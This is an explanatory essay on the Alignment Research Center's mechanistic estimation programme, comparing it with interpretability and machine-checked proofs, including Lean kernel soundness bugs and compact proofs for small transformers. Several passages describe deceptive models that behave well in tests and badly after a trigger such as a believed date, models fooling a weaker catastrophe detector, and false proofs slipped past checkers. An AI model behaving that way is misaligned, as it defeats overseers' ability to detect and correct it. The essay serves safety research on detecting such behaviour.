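# Must an explanation of a neural network be human-readable to be useful for safety? Mechanistic estimation and interpretability compared

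## Explanations for people and explanations for algorithms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by breaking it into components and algorithms that people can understand. Much of its appeal comes from safety, because someone who knew how a model worked might be able to predict what it would do in untested situations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, shares that hope but rejects most of the field's assumption that people must be able to understand the explanations. ARC wants explanations that a computer program can use to predict a network's behaviour, even if no person can follow them.

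### Networks and their average outputs

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as an encoded text or image, and outputs numbers. In the simplest design, the numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as "replace a negative number with zero". The results go on to the next layer. The network is usually written as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's answers on a set of examples. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide from 2026, a modern model has millions of neurons and trillions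 of weights.

Anyone who has the model can inspect all of this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one can record every weight and every intermediate value, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity, not opacity. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, a conversation with Mounk, the interpretability researcher David Bau says that a neuroscientist can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals from an artificial network within minutes. The term "black box" is slightly misleading, because the contents are visible but there are far too many of them to take in.

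Many questions about a network come down to its expected output, which is its average output over some distribution of inputs, with likelier inputs counting for more. Questions about danger can take this form too. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the 2025 post that sets out ARC's current approach, attaches a second program to the model: a catastrophe detector $C$, which looks at each output of the model $M$ and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. With inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, the quantity of interest is

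$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

An average of zeros and ones is the proportion of ones, so this is the probability that an input from $D$ leads to a catastrophe. Computing it exactly would require running the model on every possible input. There are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs even when each is only 100 bits long, so in practice people estimate the probability.

### What a million clean runs leave open

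The standard estimation method is sampling, which means running the model on $N$ random inputs and averaging the results. It requires no knowledge of how the model works, and for common events it is very hard to beat. If a model fails one time in ten, a thousand runs will usually estimate the rate to within a percentage point or two.

Sampling breaks down when failures are very rare. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. At a failure rate of three in a million, a model has only a 5% chance of getting through a million runs without failing, so a clean record is decent evidence against rates that high or higher. Mark Xu, then at ARC, put the limit in about the same place in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, saying that after a million clean samples, the true rate cannot be much more than one in a million. If the rate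 is one in a billion, however, the chance of a clean record is 99.9%, so a million runs can barely distinguish this model from one that never fails. Yet it would fail about once a day if it handled a billion requests a day.

The problem gets worse without limit as events get rarer. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), the paper from which ARC's programme grew, gives an extreme case in which telling a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ by sampling would take about $2^{256}$ samples. It also lists two weaknesses of sampling that are unrelated to rarity. Samples from one distribution are a poor guide to behaviour on another, and they do not reveal when a model gives the right answer for an unexpected reason.

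Knowing a model's structure can make it possible to estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by sampling. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which someone looks inside the detector and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one in a million inputs, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this probability, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

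This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, and the separate measurements would look the same. The estimate does need fewer runs, but it relies on the structural claim of independence in place of the evidence the missing runs would have provided.

### Deduction from structure, induction from examples

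ARC calls an estimate mechanistic when it is deduced from the network's structure. Sampling is inductive because it generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones. The difference is clearest when the two methods give very different answers.

*Competing with sampling* gives an example. A network takes strings of $n$ bits. A rough argument from its weights suggests that its average output is 0, and nothing else is known about how it works. The network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average, since it treats the hundred inputs as representative. The mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$, which for 100-bit inputs is less than one part in $10^{28}$. It counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, because nothing yet known about the network's structure connects the tested inputs to the untested ones.

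This looks perverse, and it is badly wrong if the network does always output 1. Christiano and colleagues grant that a thousand runs which all give 1 are more convincing than a heuristic estimate of 1, since the runs leave no room for an overlooked consideration. But they object that the runs show there must be a reason for the pattern without showing what it is. A program whose workings somebody had deliberately scrambled could produce the same thousand 1s. ARC's answer is a bold conjecture that a network which always outputs 1 does so for a reason that can be stated briefly, and that the estimator may answer 1 once it has that statement as an input.

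But the strict rule sometimes gives a better estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview of the Alignment Research Center's programme, gives an example in which a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score of all numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. A sampler scores, say, a thousand random numbers and divides the total by a thousand, which will typically give something like 0.03 or −0.03 through luck alone. The mechanistic estimator presumes that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another. It may look at the same thousand numbers, but it divides their total by $2^{30}$, so its answer stays within a millionth of zero. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic answer is much more accurate. Both procedures use random draws, but only the sampler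 treats the thousand numbers as evidence about the other billion.

The overview's general rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, for the whole model or any part of it. By that standard, the three-condition estimate was only half mechanistic, because the multiplication came from structure but the three rates came from samples. The rule would be impractical in everyday life. The case for it here is that training has shaped the model to look good to the people who test it, and possibly to fool them. Anyone who assumed that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour would miss a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

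### Two aims

*Competing with sampling* describes nearly all other interpretability research as aiming at a partial, human understanding of networks, and ARC's own work as aiming at a full, algorithmic one. In Bau's summary, an interpretability researcher typically wants to know what information a network holds and what it uses that information for, and is satisfied with an answer for some important part of the network. ARC wants an explanation written in a formal language and complete enough to compute a number from. That explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible.

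An explanation that long would be useless to a person. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about scientific theories, comparing them to maps. A map that included every detail would have to be as big as the territory, and it wouldn't help anyone find their way. A program could still use a very long explanation, provided that it can compute something from the explanation faster than it could by running the network.

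A small example shows what this sort of explanation might contain. Christiano and colleagues take a circuit with three input bits and ask how often its output is 1. The final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates is on. If all the gates are treated as independent, each of those two gates is on with probability 3/8, which gives an estimate of 30/64 for the output. The true probability is 2/8, or 16/64. The estimate is too high because the two earlier gates share an input and tend to be on together, in which case the final gate stays off. The estimator lacked a pointer to this pair of gates, whose correlation it should track. In one method the paper sketches for arithmetic circuits, an explanation is just a list of such pairs. With three inputs, the list is short and easy to understand. For a large network, it might have billions of entries, and a person could understand each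 one yet learn nothing from the list as a whole.

The 2022 paper uses a table to compare its proposal with formal proof and interpretability. Formal proof is machine-verifiable and final. Interpretability is understandable to humans, and its conclusions are uncertain and open to revision. The paper's proposed "formal heuristic argument" would be machine-verifiable like a proof and open to revision like an interpretability finding. The fourth cell, for explanations that are both final and understandable to humans, is empty. The two research programmes are not sharply separated. A person and a program could both use the three independent conditions as an explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's founder Paul Christiano calls the most ambitious interpretability work, the kind strong enough to train a model against, quite similar to ARC's own agenda.

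### How ARC got here

The presumption of independence means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and mathematicians use it constantly. A random number below $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$, so if $x$ and $x+2$ are unrelated, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes two apart. Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is, raises the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning about $x$ and $x+1$ gives the same first estimate, which is far too high because one of the two is always even. Arguments of this kind give good guesses that a new observation can overturn. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) proposes finding a program, called a "heuristic estimator", that would handle them as reliably as a proof checker handles proofs. It lists properties the program should have and reports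 that no known program has them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds further requirements, including that an estimator's prediction of what it would estimate given more arguments should match its current estimate.

The 2022 paper uses the term "heuristic arguments", but by 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) preferred "heuristic explanation", as in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* applies the newer term to the 2022 paper as well. Throughout this period, as ARC admits in *Competing with sampling*, it had no agreed way to tell whether an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimation method to do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob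 Hilton, describes the accompanying move from rare outputs of language models back to much simpler networks with random weights. By May 2026 that work had led to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, where MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are the plain layered networks described above. Christiano, who returned to run ARC in August 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant.

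### Four parts of a safety judgement

Any safety judgement based on an explanation has four parts. The first is a question, such as how often a model will do something catastrophic on a given distribution of inputs. The second is the explanation, which describes whatever structure in the network is relevant to the question. The third is a reader, the person or program that works out what follows from the explanation. The fourth is a verdict, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a finding in words.

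With the three independent conditions, a person can read every part. The explanation fits in a sentence, the reader multiplies three numbers, and the verdict is $10^{-18}$. If the explanation is instead a formal one as long as the network, a person can't read it, but the other parts may still be readable. The program that reads it might be a few pages of code that an expert could check line by line, even though nobody could follow the calculation it performs on a trillion weights. When an interpretability researcher has labelled a few hundred components of a model, the explanation is readable as far as it goes and the reader is a person, but the verdict may be no more definite than "nothing suspicious turned up". The question in each case, from networks of ten weights up to language models, is which of the four parts a person can read, and whether the judgement is worse when a person can't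 read one of them.

People can read the question "how often will this model cause a catastrophe?", but the estimator receives a detector $C$ in its place. *Competing with sampling* suggests building $C$ from a team of GPT-5 models that investigate each output together. The detector would then also consist of weights that people can't read, and the final number would be the rate of whatever it marks. The post acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. If that happened, a person could find both the English question and the final number reassuring and be wrong about what the number measures.

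## Proofs that a computer checks and no one reads

Mathematicians trust some arguments that nobody has read in full. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof filled 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the new version in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, and reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take five months. People accept the proof because a small program has checked every step. ARC's explanations would be just as unreadable, so it matters why people trust the proof and how much of that trust would carry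 over to neural networks.

### How a proof checker works

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program for writing and checking mathematics in a formal language. In Lean, every statement is a type, as "whole number" and "text" are types in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. To check a step that uses this function, Lean only has to confirm that the function's input is a proof of P. The same sort of check stops a programmer from multiplying a number by a name. A long proof consists of millions of such steps, all of which lead back to axioms, the few statements that mathematicians accept without proof.

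The kernel runs these tests. As *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains, other software searches for a proof and writes it out as a certificate, which the kernel checks independently. The search software can be enormous and full of mistakes, because the kernel rejects any invalid certificate. That makes language models good candidates for the search. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model can try again.

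So of the four parts of the judgement, only the explanation is unreadable here. People can read the theorem, an expert can go through the kernel, and the verdict is a yes or a no.

### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. This is easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement involves nothing more advanced than whole numbers and powers. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* adds that a separate comparator program matched the statement against the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. People also need to know which axioms the proof uses. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize the same theorem, stressed that Claude's proof makes "no assumptions other than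 the axioms of mathematics".

An extra axiom can make a proof worthless. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the finite groups that don't break down into smaller ones. Van Doorn wanted only to state the theorem, and so left out the proofs by using an axiom that every proposition is true. With that axiom, the kernel would accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

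The formal statement is short, but it relies on definitions of the families and of all 26 exceptions. If one of those definitions were wrong, the kernel would be checking a theorem about a different group. Reading only the statement can therefore take an expert a while, though far less time than reading the proof.

The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills some 15,000 pages, or 10,000 by other counts. Scientific American describes it as scattered across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors. Remmert and Waldecker use its history in *Big mathematics* to study how far mathematics depends on trust and consensus. Group theorists announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the part on quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004, with an argument of more than a thousand pages.

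Specialists had each read some of the 15,000 pages and trusted the rest, and for about twenty years mathematicians generally accepted the theorem as proved even though a large piece of the proof was missing. A kernel checks every step, so it would have rejected the unfinished proof. Some fields have too few specialists to divide the reading among them. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for the argument. The check took half a year and showed that the proof was correct. AI agents now do such work in bulk. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents from the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

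### Must a proof be surveyable?

People have been uneasy about proofs that nobody can read since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that no such map could contain any of them.

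In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can take it in and check it by reading, and that nobody could do this with the computer's part of the four-color proof. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem is relying on a computer experiment and has changed the concept of proof. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with one member, Simon, so brilliant that the others start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko saw no difference in principle between "Simon says" and "by computer", even if people have better grounds for trusting computers.

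Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians another way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, and so on the reliability of whoever or whatever did them. If this reliance makes a proof experimental, many older proofs were experimental too.

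Proof assistants have since weakened the comparison with Simon. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the four-colour proof in Rocq, about 60,000 lines long according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Readers could then rely on a general checker that many other people use, instead of a program written for that one theorem. In effect, Simon now has to hand over all his working to be checked by someone who doesn't trust him. An AI system that writes 13 million lines of proof has its work checked in the same way. But Tymoczko was still right that confidence in such a theorem can't be higher than confidence in the checker, and Teller's reply doesn't refute this.

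### A false proof that passed

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, that Lean's checker had accepted. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The Lean developers, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traced the false disproof to a bug in the kernel. When certain definitions had a parameter that they never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it, so an author could put an invalid expression there undetected. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The developers posted a fix within an hour of that report.

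Days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), that bug was harmless to anyone who checked possibly dishonest proofs in the recommended way, with a comparator. Kumar's trick worked even against the comparator, as the Lean team acknowledged.

The standard defence against such bugs is to run several kernels by different programmers, since one programmer may think of what another missed. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents one such kernel, observes that these bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. Lean has kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Yet Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative, because an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept an expression that the official kernel had failed to inspect. The kernel from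 *Lean4Lean* did not help either, because its code for such definitions is translated from the official kernel's.

If two checkers' mistakes were independent, like the three conditions behind the estimate of $10^{-18}$, the chance that both would pass the same false proof would be tiny. That reasoning fails when someone searches for a false proof that both will accept. (Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.) Such a search is a concern for safety because the proof may come from an AI system that is trying to get a false statement accepted.

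Human readers did better than the checkers here. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. The same post offers a bet that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past the checker now looks too strong. Still, this kind of error is unusually easy to repair, because a fixed kernel can recheck all existing proofs without anyone reading them.

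### What the proofs about 123 libraries guarantee

To verify software, someone has to choose which properties to prove, and the guarantee is only as useful as that choice. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Because fuzzing only samples the possible inputs, it can miss rare failures.

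A fuzz test is a short program that feeds arbitrary data to some of a library's functions. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and then wrote proofs, which Rocq checked. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). According to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026), they show that for each of 239 entry points, and for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could establish this.

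The attempt to prove it also revealed bugs that testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. When Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and proved the property for the corrected version.

The guarantee has limits, mostly because of how the property is worded. It covers only single-threaded programs for one processor family, RISC-V, running in a mathematical model of Linux. It doesn't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call. The property also doesn't require correct output, so a decompression library that always returned the wrong file but never crashed would pass.

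A verified program can also fail because of a bug in the unverified code it relies on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the verified program needs to run. The proofs about zlib were sound, but nobody had proved anything about the runtime.

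Proofs about large neural networks also exist, but for a modest property. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that, in a test on a model with 400 billion weights, checking the proof for a request of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) took about 17 seconds. Someone still has to review the Lean statements by hand, because the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean version and its running code all describe the same protocol. The proof also doesn't show whether the reply was safe or what the model would do with any other input.

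### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

A safety judgement usually needs a claim about all of a model's likely inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove such claims for very small networks, with funding from ARC. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and roughly 8,000 weights. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so they could also try them all to find the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

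The researchers first worked out how one of the models finds the largest of four numbers. Its attention head, the component that sets how much each number contributes to the output, gives more weight to larger numbers. Across the models, the weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. The head then copies whatever it gives weight to into the output. Given 5, 17, 40 and 23, it puts almost all its weight on 40 and outputs 40. In the hardest case, where the other three numbers are all one smaller than the largest, the largest gets slightly over half of the weight.

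Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies. Each has two pieces. The first is a program $C$ that takes in a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument, written for people, that for every model $M$ of this design,

$$C(M)\le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

Running $C$ on a particular model gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Nobody reads the run, and the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the length of the proof.

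The argument holds for every setting of the weights, including those where the model works quite differently from the explanation. Gross and colleagues could therefore have misunderstood their network completely without proving anything false, though they would have got a low lower bound on its accuracy. The programs use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a better explanation means fewer worst-case assumptions.

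The most obvious strategy tries every input and requires no understanding of the model. The "cubic" strategy, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If 40 wins when the other numbers are 5, 5 and 23, and also when they are 17, 17 and 23, then it also wins against the mixture 5, 17 and 23. So only inputs with at most three different values need checking. Checking only these inputs and reusing some intermediate results cut the work by a factor of about four million, while the guaranteed accuracy fell only to 95%.

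"Sub-cubic" strategies avoid running through all the combinations of three values by splitting the calculation into parts and taking the worst case of each part separately. This takes less computation, but the separate worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose that one part contributes 10 when a certain number is large and 0 when it is small, and another does the opposite. The total is always 10, but the two minimums add up to 0. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on this number can take its average for each value of the number, add that to the first part before taking any minimums, and recover the 10. In the basic sub-cubic proof, this trick raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

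| Proof strategy | Operations (rounded) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified matrices for attention and for the path around it | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

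The guarantee in the last row covers about 57 of the 17 million inputs.

A better understanding of the networks clearly made the proofs shorter. The part that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten deals with how the network copies the chosen number, and they had no good account of how its matrices do this. A more accurate understanding also helped. Many of the short proofs treat the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. These proofs tended to give better guarantees at the same length in models where this was closer to the truth, although the clearest of these trends explained only about 40% of the variation. The researchers learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

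The guarantees are weaker than they look for a safety question. The cubic proof shows that a model errs on at most 4.7% of inputs, but the true rate is about 0.08%, so the upper bound is nearly sixty times too high. A sample of ten thousand inputs would usually estimate the error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. A bound this loose on such a small network gives little hope of proving that a large model fails less than once in a billion runs.

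### Why short proofs came out loose

Much of the slack comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The matrix that sets the attention pattern is a product of several others, each of which has one large, meaningful pattern plus small leftovers. In the actual product the leftovers stay small. But a proof stays short by not multiplying the matrices out in full, so it has to allow for the leftovers lining up in the most harmful way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee trivial.

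This gets worse quickly with depth. As a rough example, suppose that each unit in a layer adds up a thousand small errors with random signs. Most of them cancel, so the total is typically about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ times the size of one error. If they all had the same sign, it would be a thousand times the size. A proof that can't rule this out overstates the error by a factor of about 32, or about 32,000 if the same thing happens in each of three layers. The weights determine the signs, but finding them requires the full calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel.

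The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued in 2024 that this is a general obstacle, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. It cited the digits of $\pi$ and the Collatz conjecture. Each digit seems to turn up a tenth of the time in $\pi$, but nobody had proved it at the time. The Collatz conjecture has a good informal argument behind it. If the numbers behave randomly, each tripling comes with two halvings on average, so the sequence tends to shrink by about a quarter between one odd number and the next. A proof would have to rule out every pattern in the numbers that could keep a sequence growing.

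Interpretability researchers routinely assume that no other part of a network cancels the effect they are explaining. ARC gives the example of an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into another neuron. Researchers take this connection as an explanation of the second neuron's behaviour unless somebody finds an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. A proof would have to show that no such detector exists.

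ARC had favoured estimates over strict proofs since its 2022 paper, and it took the transformer experiment as a demonstration of why. Writing proofs has become far easier since then. Gross and Agrawal also co-wrote Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries, where an AI system wrote proofs on a scale that no human team could have attempted. This weakens any objection to proofs about neural networks that rests on the labour of writing them, but it doesn't answer ARC's objection that no proof of manageable length may exist for a large network. People also write software in separate pieces with definite jobs, which helps a prover, whereas nothing in ordinary training forces a network to have that structure.

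The method is now used mainly to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use it, and describes the general scheme as a verifier $V(\theta,E)$ that takes a network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ and returns a guaranteed minimum for performance. A precise, accurate explanation makes the guarantee tighter and the proof shorter. ARC's estimators take the same two inputs but return a best guess.

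Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, built such an estimator for the transformers that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof, but where the proof bounds each error term, Wu's program approximates the term by assuming that the leftovers have no hidden structure. Its estimates come much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees do, but they can be too high as well as too low. An analyst who overlooks some structure when writing a proof gets a guarantee that is too low, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The same oversight in an estimator could make a network look safer than it is, and ARC's only protection against that is to search thoroughly for structure beforehand.

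## The proposal for explanations that only an algorithm reads

Wu could build his estimator because Gross and colleagues had already worked out by hand how their transformers find the largest number. Nobody will do that for a model with a trillion weights. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center proposed that one program find the explanation and another use it, without a person reading it.

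### Training against an estimate

The proposal starts from a way of making a model safer. Developers build a catastrophe detector $C$ and then run two searches against each other. One adjusts the distribution of inputs $D$ to make catastrophes more likely, while the other adjusts the model $M$ to make them less likely:

$$\min_M\,\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

Developers already do something similar in adversarial training. A red team looks for inputs that make the model behave badly, and the developers retrain the model until those inputs no longer cause misbehavior. Under ARC's scheme, the red team can describe a distribution that contains such inputs instead of having to find an actual one, as long as an estimator can work out how often they occur.

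Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* shows why that might be easier. Suppose a model constantly estimates what year it is, and behaves well until it concludes that 2032 has arrived. A red team could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model would detect errors, such as an implausible president. So the red team randomizes the president's name and every other detail it is unsure about. The model would classify nearly all the resulting articles as fake, but might accept a few as real. The estimator must find in the weights that the bad behaviour starts when several internal checks all pass, and estimate how often that would happen.

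The estimate can be rough. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), which set out an earlier form of the scheme, argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a model to take by accident. A model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause a catastrophe should therefore fail far more often than a harmless one, even if both rates are tiny, and the estimator only has to distinguish the two.

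The detector can be imperfect too. In the 2024 version it is a weaker AI system that developers trust. It gets extra time to study each action, question the stronger model and run experiments, so it is too slow to check everything the model does after release. Developers therefore need to know the failure rate beforehand. A detector that catches only a small share of catastrophes would still help to separate deceptive models from harmless ones. The scheme fails if the model can identify catastrophes that the detector can never catch. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which adds a program $A$ that returns 1 when an output passes the detector for an unusual reason, and trains the model to lower $\mathbb{E}[\max\{C(M(x)),A(x)\}]$. According to ARC's 2026 overview, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture.

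David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the red team's side of the scheme would work. In his post *Low probability estimation*, he argues that it is very hard to describe a distribution in which every sample looks realistic. He also discusses a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Any distribution the red team could sample from would give the correct factors such a low probability that the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise. ARC wants to allow distributions that people can define but can't sample from, such as "inputs that contain the correct factors". Matolcsi knew of no proposal for making this work.

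### How much the structure saves

Knowing that the three one-in-a-million conditions are independent reduces the runs needed from $10^{18}$ to three million. ARC's 2024 version has a more extreme case, in which the detector marks an action as catastrophic only if it is too large in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature of the model controls each direction and is active on one input in a hundred, the estimate is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$. A few thousand runs would be enough to measure the 20 rates.

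In Matolcsi's version of the example, a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts, and multiplying the rates gives $8\times10^{-12}$. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. If the three properties always occurred together, the rate would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so even a perfect analysis of the weights might miss it.

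According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that the estimator only has to know as much as the model does. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, its weights should reflect this and the explanation should include it. This standard seems reasonable for catching a model that plans to misbehave, since such a model needs some idea of when it will have the opportunity. It is much less helpful for predicting accidents, which the model has no reason to foresee. Matolcsi also says that in a year at ARC he never worked out exactly what it means for a model to "know" a probability.

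### An explanation as large as the network

These examples use English names for convenience. ARC expects real networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for anyone to understand in full, and conditions that no word describes. It wants a method that keeps working as models grow, so the method can't depend on people understanding them. It also wants the method to capture everything a network has learned. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano says that ARC never expects to drop fine detail as it moves to larger models, only to use more computing power on them. A summary short enough for a person to understand would leave out most of that detail.

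Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for the result, which is a formal object that an algorithm takes as input. The object explains a network only in the sense that the algorithm can deduce estimates from it. ARC also calls it "advice" and writes it as $\pi$. In the formal conjecture, $\pi$ is a string of bits with no set format.

ARC has worked on one fairly concrete case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer and trained output weights. Such a network is close to a complicated polynomial in its inputs, and the advice is a large table of the polynomial's coefficients. The estimator combines these into the mean, variance and higher cumulants (further summary statistics) of the value the network computes just before its last step. From those it can work out the network's average output. Each entry in the table is a number with no obvious meaning. In 2025, ARC had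 the table but was still working on how to combine the entries quickly enough.

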